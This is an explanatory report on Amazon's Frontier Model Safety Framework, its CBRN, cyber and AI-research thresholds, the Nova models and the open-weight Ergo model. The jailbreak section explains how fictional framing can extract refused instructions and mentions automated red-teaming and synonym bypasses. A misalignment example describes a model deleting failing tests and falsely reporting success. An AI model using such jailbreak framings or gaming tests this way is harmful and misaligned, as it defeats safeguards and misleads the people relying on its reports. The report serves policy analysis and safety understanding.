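# Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework and its reliance on Anthropic

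## Where the Framework came from

In February 2025, Amazon published its Frontier Model Safety Framework (the Framework), a policy on severe harm from artificial intelligence. Its central promise is that Amazon will not deploy any of its own AI models that exceed certain risk thresholds without appropriate safeguards. The thresholds concern weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. About a dozen AI developers have published documents of this kind, most of them after a group of companies promised the British and South Korean governments in May 2024 to do so.

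Amazon develops the Nova family of AI models. Through Bedrock, a product of its cloud business Amazon Web Services, it sells access to Nova and to many other companies' models, including Claude from the AI company Anthropic, in which Amazon is a large investor. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a disclosure under a G7 scheme, describes the company as "both a developer and deployer of AI" but mainly covers Nova. The Framework applies only to frontier models that Amazon develops, so it does not cover Claude, even when a customer buys access to Claude from Amazon.

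Two questions remain: what the Framework commits Amazon to do about Nova, and who does the safety work when another company built the most capable models Amazon sells.

### How a safety framework works

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The companies that made the 2024 promise signed a stricter definition, which covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" (AGORA's archive copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Taken literally, this would exempt a company whose models trail the leaders, but Amazon has not claimed that exemption. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, it calls Nova Premier "frontier-scale" and reports tests of it under the Framework.

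A frontier safety framework is a developer's written rule for when a model is too dangerous to release as it stands. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates the autonomous capabilities of AI models. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) dates the idea of such frameworks to METR's own work in 2023. Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI calls its version a Preparedness Framework, and other companies use other names, but the logic is much the same.

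Suppose a company worries that a model could guide an untrained person through making a chemical weapon. It sets that capability as a threshold, ideally before any of its models come close, and tests each new model for it. If a model falls short of the threshold, the company can release it with ordinary protections. If the model reaches the threshold, the company has to add more protections, such as filters that block requests about nerve agents and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the filters. The company then tests the model again with the new protections on. If testers can still get the instructions, the company doesn't release the model.

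Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe this as an "if-then" relationship between two measurements, how dangerous the model is and how well its safeguards work. A given level of danger requires a given level of protection, and a company that cannot provide that protection should pause. They say the company should set this rule early because some harms from AI could be irreversible or global, so it could be too late to learn from accidents, which is how aviation and nuclear power developed much of their safety practice. An explicit limit on risk also lets outsiders notice if the company later relaxes it.

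Developers attach different consequences to reaching a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body in which Amazon takes part. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) treats thresholds as points at which a model's potential risks warrant "deeper inspection" and, in some cases, heightened safeguards. Amazon's rule, as written, is stricter because it bars the public release of a model that reaches one of its thresholds without mitigation.

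### Uplift, red teaming, jailbreaks and misalignment

Uplift is the improvement in what a person can do with a model, compared with what the same person could do without it. Suppose forty biology undergraduates each write a plan for a difficult laboratory procedure, half using only the internet and half using the internet and the model. If the students with the model write much better plans, the difference is uplift, and a controlled comparison like this is called an uplift study. A model can produce alarming text without adding any danger, because text that only repeats what is in a library book gives no uplift. Amazon therefore compares its models with publicly available research and existing tools such as internet search.

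Red teaming is testing in which people try to make a model behave harmfully. For example, a company might hire a chemist to pose as a poisoner for a week and record all the useful information the model provides. Amazon says it uses in-house experts and outside vendors for red teaming, and brings in specialised firms and academics when the risk requires expert knowledge.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a model that refuses to give bomb-making instructions might provide them when asked to write a thriller scene in which an engineer recites them to an apprentice. A safeguard that blocks direct requests may therefore do little to stop a determined person, so a company has to test its protections as well as its model. Amazon says its input filters should catch jailbreaks, and it promises a process for fixing those that people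 report.

In all of these cases, a person wants the harm and uses the model as a tool, which is misuse. Misalignment is when the model pursues aims its developer did not intend. A criminal who has a model write ransomware is misusing it. If a programmer asks a model to fix faulty software, and the model instead deletes the tests that reveal the fault and reports success, the model is misaligned, and nobody involved wanted that result. The two problems also need different remedies, because a filter for malicious requests would not flag the programmer's request, which was not malicious.

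The Framework is about misuse, and Amazon defines its thresholds as capabilities that could cause significant harm to the public "if misused". METR's comparison of twelve companies' policies shows that this was a choice. Google DeepMind lists misalignment as a separate risk category, and Naver and xAI list loss of control, while Amazon lists neither. Amazon's closest threshold covers automated AI research, but its stated concern there is also mainly what the resulting models would make possible, such as enhanced weapons. Amazon includes "alignment training" among its safeguards, but this means training a model to meet the company's design objectives, not checking whether the model has acquired aims of its own.

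### What the companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, Amazon made the promise that led to the Framework. The United Kingdom and South Korea hosted the summit together, six months after an earlier one at Bletchley Park in England. Amazon had submitted an account of its practices for the Bletchley summit. AGORA's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) summarises that account as covering model evaluation, security measures and vulnerability reporting, among other things. In Seoul the governments wanted something more specific.

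Sixteen organisations signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the text that AGORA reproduces. They included Amazon and its cloud rivals Microsoft and Google. The others were OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Cohere, Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Samsung Electronics, IBM, Naver from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. The signatories undertook to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they had chosen them, and give specific examples of situations that would count as intolerable. They would also set out in advance how they would keep risks below the thresholds and what they would do if a model reached one. If mitigations could not keep the risks below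 the thresholds, they committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each signatory would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, to show that it had done this.

David Zapolsky, Amazon's general counsel, endorsed the commitments in the UK government press release announcing them, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. He said they were in many ways "the culmination of a multi-year effort to establish global norms".

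The commitments were voluntary and, as AWSInsider's *Amazon Joins Microsoft, Google in Putting Limits on Its AI Tech* (2024) noted, carried no legal weight. The wording also gives companies considerable discretion. Each company sets its own thresholds, though it should take input from trusted parties such as its home government. It may withhold details from the public if disclosure would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. It must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its models and its compliance. It may change its approach later if it publishes its reasons.

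Amazon ties the Framework to the Seoul commitments on its opening page, but promises less than it signed on one point. The Seoul clause covers both development and deployment. Amazon undertakes not to deploy a model whose risks it cannot mitigate, but does not promise to stop developing one. METR compared twelve policies and found conditions for halting development in eight of them, but not in Amazon's. The omission matters to the extent that a model can do damage before release, for example if someone steals its weights.

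### The Paris deadline

By the time of the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, safety frameworks had gone from rare to something like an industry norm. When METR first compared them in August 2024, it had three to work with, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An early-2025 version of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has eleven, adding those from Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, whose framework was a draft. NVIDIA's followed, and the March 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements* lists twelve. Amazon published its framework in the month its promise fell due, neither early nor late compared with the other companies.

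The Midas Project, a group that tracked the signatories, took 10 February 2025 as the deadline. In a press release carried by EIN Presswire (2025) nine days later, it reported that a majority of the original sixteen had not met every component of the commitment, and named Mistral AI, Meta and xAI. METR lists Meta among the companies with a framework, so the Midas Project was judging companies on more than whether they had published one.

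Four more organisations eventually joined the sixteen. The UK government added names to its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, just before the Paris meeting. Sources differ on how many of the twenty defaulted. Stelling and colleagues list six: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) puts the number at eight. IBM and Samsung appear to account for the difference. According to a later version of METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM only summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

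Amazon gets this history slightly wrong in the Nova Premier paper, where it judges the model safe for release under "our commitments made at the 2025 Paris AI Safety Summit". The commitments were made in Seoul, and the Paris summit was the companies' deadline for acting on them.

### How much such a document binds

SaferAI, the organisation where Stelling and colleagues did their assessment, rated the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria that it adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Amazon scored 18%, which was the median.

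| What SaferAI scored | Amazon | Median | Highest-scoring company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification: which dangers the company looks for | 11% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation: how it defines and measures unacceptable risk | 16% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Risk treatment: what safeguards it commits to | 23% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance: who decides, and who checks | 21% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
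| Overall | 18% | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

Amazon's middling position is probably more informative than its 18% score, because Stelling and colleagues chose a deliberately aspirational benchmark and no company reached half marks in any of the four areas. The Framework is ordinary by the standards of its peers, and its weakest area is identifying which dangers to look for. Stelling and colleagues scored only what each company had written in its framework, not its other publications or its conduct, so a careful company that writes little would do badly. A company that makes good commitments but doesn't keep them could do well. They note that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. SaferAI also helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

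The broader complaint in the assessment is that companies leave themselves too much discretion. They write that they "may consider" a measure or will act "as appropriate", and they set thresholds with words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. Amazon's central promise also depends on such a word. The company will deploy a model above a threshold once "appropriate" safeguards are in place, and its senior leadership decides when they are.

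Companies also revise these documents. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4 in 2026. Amazon calls the Framework "a living document" and commits to revisiting it at least once a year. Revision is reasonable in a field that changes this fast, but Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened a commitment without a clear justification.

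Since 2024, two jurisdictions have given frameworks some legal force. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, and those who sign must supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues write that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation, and they acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability. A company under such a law therefore has some reason to keep its wording vague.

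## The Nova models and the organisation that builds them

Amazon concluded in April 2025 that Nova Premier, then its most capable model, fell below all three of the Framework's thresholds. This conclusion is less informative if Nova Premier was well behind the leading models, because such a model would probably pass even if its developer tested it carelessly. Amazon has since released a second generation of Nova and stopped developing most of the family. In December 2026 it released Ergo, a much larger model whose weights anyone can download.

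### From Nova to Ergo

Amazon introduced Nova in December 2024 and sold it mainly to businesses, through Bedrock. *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (Amazon, 2025) describes five models. Pro, Lite and Micro write text, with Pro the most capable and Micro the fastest and cheapest. Canvas makes images and Reel makes videos.

Amazon (2025) published *Amazon Nova Premier*, its report on the next model, on 30 April 2025. Premier could take in a document of more than 400 pages or a 90-minute video at once. Amazon also intended it as a "teacher" for distillation, a technique that trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs. A Bedrock customer could use Premier to improve its own version of Pro, Lite or Micro, which would cost less to run than Premier.

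Nova 2, a family of four models, followed on 2 December 2025. In its technical report, Amazon describes Lite as a cheap, fast model for everyday business tasks and Pro as the most capable. Omni works with text, images, video and audio, and can generate both text and images. Sonic holds spoken conversations. Lite, Pro and Omni can reason step by step before they answer, and customers choose how much of this reasoning to pay for. Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026) tested Lite in *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, and identify it as the model in the series that Amazon made generally available. Their results therefore do not cover the more capable Pro.

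By July 2026 Amazon had begun to wind down Premier, Omni, Reel and Canvas, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Amazon winds down most flagship AI models in strategy overhaul*, which relays reporting by Business Insider. The Decoder reported in *Amazon reportedly scales back its Nova AI models* that existing customers can still use these models, but Amazon no longer develops them. Amazon kept Nova 2 Lite and Nova 2 Sonic, and moved the freed resources to a single new flagship. Business Insider expected the flagship at re:Invent, Amazon Web Services' annual conference, possibly under the Nova name.

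The new model appeared there on 1 December 2026 as Ergo. Amazon (2026) says in *Introducing Amazon Ergo* that it designed the model for software engineering and for agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and uses 55 billion of them to process each token (a word or piece of a word). It handles only text. Customers can use it on Bedrock or download the weights and run it themselves. A faster "turbo" version is in limited preview.

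The licence is free and allows commercial use and modification, subject to Amazon's acceptable use policy. However, International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* (2026) notes that a company needs a separate agreement if it sells access to AI models and belongs to a group earning more than $20 million a year. Hardware is a more practical limit. The most compressed version needs at least four of Nvidia's GB300 processors, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. A home computer therefore can't run it, but a company or university could run it on rented machines.

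Ergo is not branded as a Nova model, but the Framework covers any frontier model that Amazon develops. Amazon's launch page calls Ergo a "frontier open-weights model", so the company would find it hard to argue that the Framework does not apply.

### How far Amazon trails

Amazon's technical reports compare each generation of Nova models with rival models from the same period. Two of the tests are relevant to the Framework's concerns: GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for a model to fix.

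| Model | Amazon's report | GPQA Diamond | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | April 2025 | 57.1% | 42.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without step-by-step reasoning | April 2025 | 68.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4.5 | April 2025 | 71.4% | 38.0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | December 2025 | 79.6% | 53.6% |
| Nova 2 Pro | December 2025 | 81.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | December 2025 | 83.4% | 77.2% |
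| GPT-5.1 | December 2025 | 88.1% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | December 2025 | 91.9% | 76.2% |

Premier was clearly behind on science. It beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on software but trailed Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 20 points. Amazon made that comparison with Claude's step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the gap to the best models of that spring was probably larger.

Seven months later Nova 2 Lite, which Amazon markets on its low price, scored more than 20 points above Premier on the science questions. A finding that one Amazon model is below a threshold therefore goes out of date quickly. Pro scored nearly as high as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on science but about 15 points below all three rivals on software. Pro could reach 70.0% on software with more computation and Amazon's own supporting software, but Anthropic reported 82.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extra computation.

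Amazon claims in its technical report that Pro "matches or exceeds" its leading rivals across broad benchmarks. The counts in its launch announcement are more modest: Pro did at least as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 10 of 16 benchmarks, as GPT-5.1 on 8 of 16, and as Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 8 of 18.

Results from outside Amazon vary with the task. Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models independently, gave Pro 92.7% on a test of using software tools to help telecoms customers, a higher score than any of the rivals Amazon listed. On Scale AI's MCP Atlas, which tests whether a model can pick the right tools from a large pool and use them in the right order, Lite passed 24.6% of the tasks and Gemini 3 Pro Preview passed 54.1%. Nova 2 seems to have been strong on structured business procedures and weaker on open-ended work.

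Ergo is closer to the leaders on some measures. According to International Business Times, it scored 38 on Artificial Analysis's overall index, second among open-weight models to the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 46.6. Closed models, which their developers do not release for download, score higher still. Amazon's launch page compares Ergo with several of them, and the selection below includes independently run leaderboards and Amazon's own tests. Claude Opus 4.8 represents the previous generation of closed models.

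| Test | Run by | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench-AA (professional work) | Independent leaderboard | 70.0 | 73.3 | 69.5 | 68.5 | 76.4 | 45.6 |
| Briefcase-AA 1.1 (professional work, Elo rating) | Independent leaderboard | 1615 | 1672 | 1797 | 1570 | 1783 | 1321 |
| AI SWE (software engineering) | Amazon | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 80.8 | 78.7 | 40.8 |
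| Ultra Long Horizon | Amazon | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 44.9 | 72.6 | 5.7 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | Amazon | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 67.9 | 70.2 | 9.0 |

Ergo scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on AutomationBench-AA, but it scores about a third as high as they do on scientific tasks and less than half as high on very long tasks. Those gaps matter more here than the lead, because making a weapon or attacking a well-defended network is long technical work that has little in common with office automation.

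Ergo outscores other open-weight models on all three of Amazon's internal tests, while Kimi beats it on eight of the nine public ones. Amazon says it kept the internal tasks out of Ergo's training data, but outsiders cannot check the results. On the same internal tests, Ergo scores well below the newest closed models.

Two Amazon executives have rated Ergo differently. Matt Wood, the chief AI and technology officer of Amazon Web Services, told ITPro in *AWS unveils Amazon Ergo, a new open-weight AI model* (2026) that Ergo is "in the mix on the frontier". Peter DeSantis, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's models, told the conference that it falls short of the latest closed models, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* (2026). The scores fit DeSantis's account better.

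Premier's pass under the Framework is thus weak evidence about how Amazon would handle a dangerous model. A model that far behind the leaders was likely to pass, and the result did not require Amazon to add safeguards or delay a launch. A similar result for Ergo would need closer scrutiny, since Ergo beats Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both from the previous generation of closed models, on all three internal tests and on the scientific one.

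### The AGI group and its San Francisco lab

Amazon's Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) group, which formed in 2023, built Nova under Rohit Prasad's leadership. The group's name refers to AI that could do most of the intellectual work people can do.

In 2024 the company added the Amazon AGI SF Lab in San Francisco for longer-term research. According to Dagens PS's *Efter miljardsatsningen*, the lab began with about 50 people recruited from the start-up Adept, including Adept's co-founder and chief executive, David Luan. The Decoder calls this an acquisition of Adept, but Dagens PS and Playtech's *Amazon trage frâna în cursa AI* describe Amazon hiring Adept's staff.

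Amazon said in the post announcing the lab that it would first work on "useful AI agents that can take actions in the digital and physical worlds". This work produced Nova Act, a tool for building agents that operate a web browser. Such an agent might log in to a supplier's website, find an invoice and copy its details into a form. When Amazon launched Nova Act as a full service in December 2025, it claimed 90% reliability on browser tasks that early customers had built. Customers had presumably adjusted those tasks until they worked, so the figure is weak evidence of how well an agent would handle an unfamiliar website.

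The leadership then changed almost completely. In December 2025 Amazon put its AGI work under DeSantis, a veteran of its cloud business, and Prasad left around the end of the year. More than a dozen of the San Francisco lab's founding members also left, including Luan. By July 2026, when Amazon cut jobs in the AGI group, it had closed the lab, which had about 80 staff at its peak.

A team called Frontier Model Research is now responsible for Amazon's flagship work. It is led by Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor who specialises in robotics and reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. He joined Amazon in 2024, when it hired the founders of the robotics start-up Covariant. Ergo's launch page carries this team's name, whereas the Nova reports carried the AGI group's. The older name may be falling out of use. Anews's *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster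 inference chip* (2026) still describes DeSantis as head of the AGI unit, but MarketBeat lists his responsibilities as foundational AI, custom chips and quantum computing.

The new team built the infrastructure behind Ergo from scratch in 11 months, according to Mediasat's *Amazon releases Ergo, an AI model companies can run on their own* (2026), so the work must have begun around the time DeSantis took over. DeSantis said the company "did go quiet for a little while" because it needed time to retool, as Khaleej Times reported in *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch* (2026). He added that more models would follow.

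These changes matter because the Framework leaves the final judgement about safeguards to senior leadership. Prasad led Nova when Amazon published the Framework and when it judged Premier safe to release. DeSantis and Abbeel were in charge when Amazon released Ergo.

### Where the safety staff sit

Krishna and colleagues sign their evaluation of Nova 2 Lite as "Amazon Nova Responsible AI", which places them within the product line whose models they test. Testers who work closely with developers can get a fault corrected before launch, and the Premier report says that red-teaming findings did lead to improvements. But the testers may also answer to managers who want the model to ship.

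People outside the Nova team did some of the safety evaluation of Premier. One of Amazon's security teams ran the cyber red teaming. Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, helped assess the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and METR reviewed the results on automated AI research. Amazon also paid for narrower studies, such as one by the Gomes Group on whether calling a chemical by a synonym could get past the model's protections.

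It is unclear whether the same staff tested Ergo. Amazon says it assessed the model for harmful content, agent behaviour and privacy, according to Business Today's *Amazon unveils Ergo, its first open weight AI model*. That description does not show whether Amazon also tested Ergo against the Framework's thresholds.

The safety research that Amazon cites in its Nova work is mostly about how to test models. For Premier, Amazon extended FLIRT to cover more languages and images. FLIRT is an automated red-teaming method from 2023 in which a program writes hostile prompts and uses the ones that succeed to write better ones. At least one Amazon paper also looks beyond misuse: *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI*, which appears on AWS's page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and papers. Its title suggests that it concerns risks from models following strategies of their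 own, which the Framework omits.

Abbeel also has some background in the subject, as a co-author of StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark for judging whether a jailbreak gets harmful help from a model or only an empty answer. It predates his arrival at Amazon, and the Nova team later used it to test Premier. He now runs Amazon's flagship project and knows how jailbreaks work, but one paper does not show how he would weigh safety against a launch date.

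### Safety work for a developer behind the frontier

A company that trails its competitors has a reasonable case for a smaller safety operation. Criminals will generally prefer a better model, so a weaker one adds little danger if the better one is easy to get. This argument applies well to Premier. It even applies somewhat to Ergo, because Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights are already public, scores higher on most public tests.

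But a company can use that argument to excuse almost any release, because it makes the least careful developer's model the standard for everyone else. Shakeel Hashim raised this worry in Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, in December 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model without reporting any safety tests. Hashim thought the model probably was not capable enough to be dangerous, but he feared that American companies would use such releases to justify cutting corners themselves.

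The Framework's thresholds are also fixed levels of capability, so a company that stays a constant distance behind the leaders will still reach them. Hashim reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all warned by then that their models were close to being truly dangerous, above all in helping novices to develop biological weapons. A year later, on Amazon's software tests, Ergo outscored models newer than those. Skill at programming does not imply skill at biology, and Ergo may be harmless in that respect, but Amazon cannot know this from the rankings and would have to test for it.

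Open weights make an early test more important. When a company runs a model on its own servers, it can block dangerous requests, watch for suspicious customers and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. Anyone who downloads the weights can remove the model's refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Hashim gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that still circulates although its distributors withdrew it after people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Even on Bedrock, Amazon stores neither Ergo's prompts nor its outputs, which protects customers' privacy but prevents Amazon from looking back through the history of a customer it comes to suspect.

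Amazon's plans strengthen the case for building the safety apparatus early. Its Framework concerns risks that arise as models "scale in size and capability" and that need specialised evaluation methods. The company calls Ergo a first step towards safe frontier AI and intends to train larger models. Its next AI chip, due in the second half of 2027, should have ten times the computing performance of the current one. An uplift study requires recruited participants, expert graders and a well-designed task. A company that waits until a model looks dangerous may not have time to arrange these before launch.

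Amazon can also afford it, since its chip business alone passed an annual revenue rate of $25 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At re:Invent, the company announced Greenlight, a service that enforces rules on customers' agents from outside the environment in which the agents run. Amazon therefore already invests in controlling AI when customers will pay for it, but no customer will pay for testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

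A modest safety operation was defensible for Premier, and probably for Nova 2 Lite, since both were well behind the leading models and Amazon kept control of the weights. It is much harder to defend for Ergo and its successors. Building more evaluation capacity than it needs would waste a sum that is small for Amazon, but having too little could lead it to release the weights of a dangerous model, which it could not undo.

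## The three capability thresholds

Amazon's Framework has three short definitions, called Critical Capability Thresholds, that determine whether Amazon must add safeguards to a model such as Ergo before releasing it. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyber operations, and automated AI research and development. The definitions appear unchanged since February 2025, while other developers have since revised theirs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which compares companies' safety practices, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe.

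Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes other ways a company could set its limits. A compute threshold would cover every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Training compute is easy to measure, but the threshold would cover large harmless models and miss small dangerous ones. A risk threshold would limit the estimated harm, as aviation regulators limit the probability of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. AI has no comparable record of failures from which to calculate such a probability. Most developers therefore base their thresholds on dangerous capabilities, which they can at least test for.

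### Weapons of mass destruction

Amazon's CBRN threshold describes a model that could coach an amateur through making and using a weapon. A model reaches it only if all of these conditions hold:

- The model gives "expert-level, interactive instruction", much as a specialist would by answering questions while the work goes on.
- The instruction provides "material uplift" beyond other publicly available research or tools.
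- The person who receives the help is not an expert in the subject.
- That person could succeed "reliably".
- The person could both "produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon.

Read literally, this threshold leaves out some alarming models. A model that can coach a novice through growing a pathogen but can't explain how to spread it would fall short, because it helps only with production. So would a model that gets one novice in fifty through the whole process, because that rate is too low to count as reliable. But if three hundred people tried, about six would succeed.

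Amazon's definition is similar to other developers' definitions but narrower than the usual one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) summarises the common test as whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to "obtain, produce, or deploy" biological threats, so help at any one stage is enough. The Forum counts Amazon's threshold as a variation of this test, although Amazon's text uses "and" instead of "or" and omits "obtain".

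The Forum also attaches a milder consequence to its threshold, which it recommends using mainly to decide on further assessments or safeguards, because information alone may not give anyone access to a laboratory or dangerous materials. Amazon bans release without safeguards once a model crosses its threshold, which is a fair reason to set a higher one. But this leaves Amazon without a rule for a model that meets the Forum's description and not Amazon's.

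The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* describes models that significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds "create/obtain and deploy" chemical or biological weapons. This definition also includes deployment, but it covers a person who buys or steals the weapon. OpenAI's lower level, as METR quotes it, covers a model that helps novices "create" known biological or chemical threats, and omits deployment. The Forum found a condition like "reliably" only at Amazon and Meta.

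Amazon's threshold is broader in two respects. It includes radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic's thresholds omit and for which OpenAI is still developing tests. Amazon also sets no minimum scale of harm, whereas Anthropic limits its threshold to weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages".

A larger difference is that Amazon's threshold covers only help to non-experts, so a model that enabled a trained virologist to design a new pathogen would not reach it. Anthropic has a separate threshold for a model that could stand in for one of the few hundred or so specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. OpenAI's higher level also covers experts who create novel threats. An expert with a novel agent could do more damage than an amateur with a known one, though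 the amateur may be the more likely attacker.

### Cyberattacks

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code that uses it. Amazon's cyber threshold again requires material uplift beyond public research and tools, here for "a moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive cyber operations. The model must enable this person to discover new, "high-value" vulnerabilities and to automate "the development and exploitation of such vulnerabilities". Attackers develop exploits rather than vulnerabilities, so Amazon presumably means the whole process from finding a flaw to breaking in.

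Many damaging attacks don't require a new flaw. If criminals used a model to break into thousands of clinics that never installed last year's security update, the model would not reach the threshold, however much harm they did, because the flaw was already known. A model that made elite hackers far more productive but was too difficult for anyone else to use would not reach it either.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) reports that developers typically test whether a model could enable novel attacks that bypass current defences or dramatically reduce the expertise needed for sophisticated attacks. Amazon's threshold combines the two, since it requires a moderately skilled person to find something new.

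OpenAI has two levels for cyber capabilities, as it does for biological and chemical ones. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High capability as one that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as one that could introduce unprecedented new pathways. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a new model. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. Amazon's and OpenAI's definitions differ, but the announcement suggests that the leading models are no longer far from a threshold like Amazon's.

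Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so Amazon's framework is more explicit about cyberattacks, even though Anthropic sells the more capable models.

### Automated AI research

Amazon's AI research threshold describes a model that could take the place of human researchers and handle every stage of creating and releasing new frontier models by itself. The resulting models must be ones that "will pose severe risk", for example by speeding up the development of CBRN weapons. The definition is not based on uplift, so it does not depend on how good rivals' models are.

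Full automation is a very demanding threshold. If a model did nine-tenths of a laboratory's work almost instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the laboratory could work up to ten times as fast without the model replacing its researchers. Real gains would probably be smaller, because experiments take time and computing power. Even so, much of the acceleration that worries Amazon could come before any model met the company's definition.

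Anthropic allows for this by giving its threshold two alternative conditions. The first, which resembles Amazon's, is that Anthropic's models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The second is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that Anthropic can plausibly attribute in large part to automation. The pace has doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years did before. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the effective scale of AI grows ninefold, and a year at double pace would multiply it by 81. A company can observe this doubling while people are still doing some of the work.

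Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework had a separate level for each of the same two ideas, according to an earlier comparison by the Future of Life Institute. A model reached one level when it substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, and the other when it could fully automate the work of an AI research team. Amazon's framework has an equivalent only for the full automation level.

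Amazon also ties the consequence to public release, but a company can use a model to speed up its own research without releasing it. The April 2026 revision of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* extends safeguards for automated research to high-risk internal uses.

### One level for each danger

Amazon has a single threshold in each domain, with no lower level to warn it that a model is getting close. Three of the leading developers arrange their thresholds differently:

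| Developer | CBRN | Cyber | AI research | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | One level | One level | One level, at full automation | None |
| Anthropic | Two levels, chemical and biological only | None | One level, with two alternative conditions | One level |
| Google DeepMind | Critical level and a lower tracked level | Critical level only | Critical levels, and a lower tracked level that also covers misalignment | The tracked level that also covers AI research |
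| OpenAI | High and Critical, biological and chemical only | High and Critical | High and Critical | Research areas without thresholds |

Google DeepMind introduced its tracked levels in April 2026 to capture significant risks that might appear before a model reaches a critical level. It also sets "alert thresholds" to flag a model that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment.

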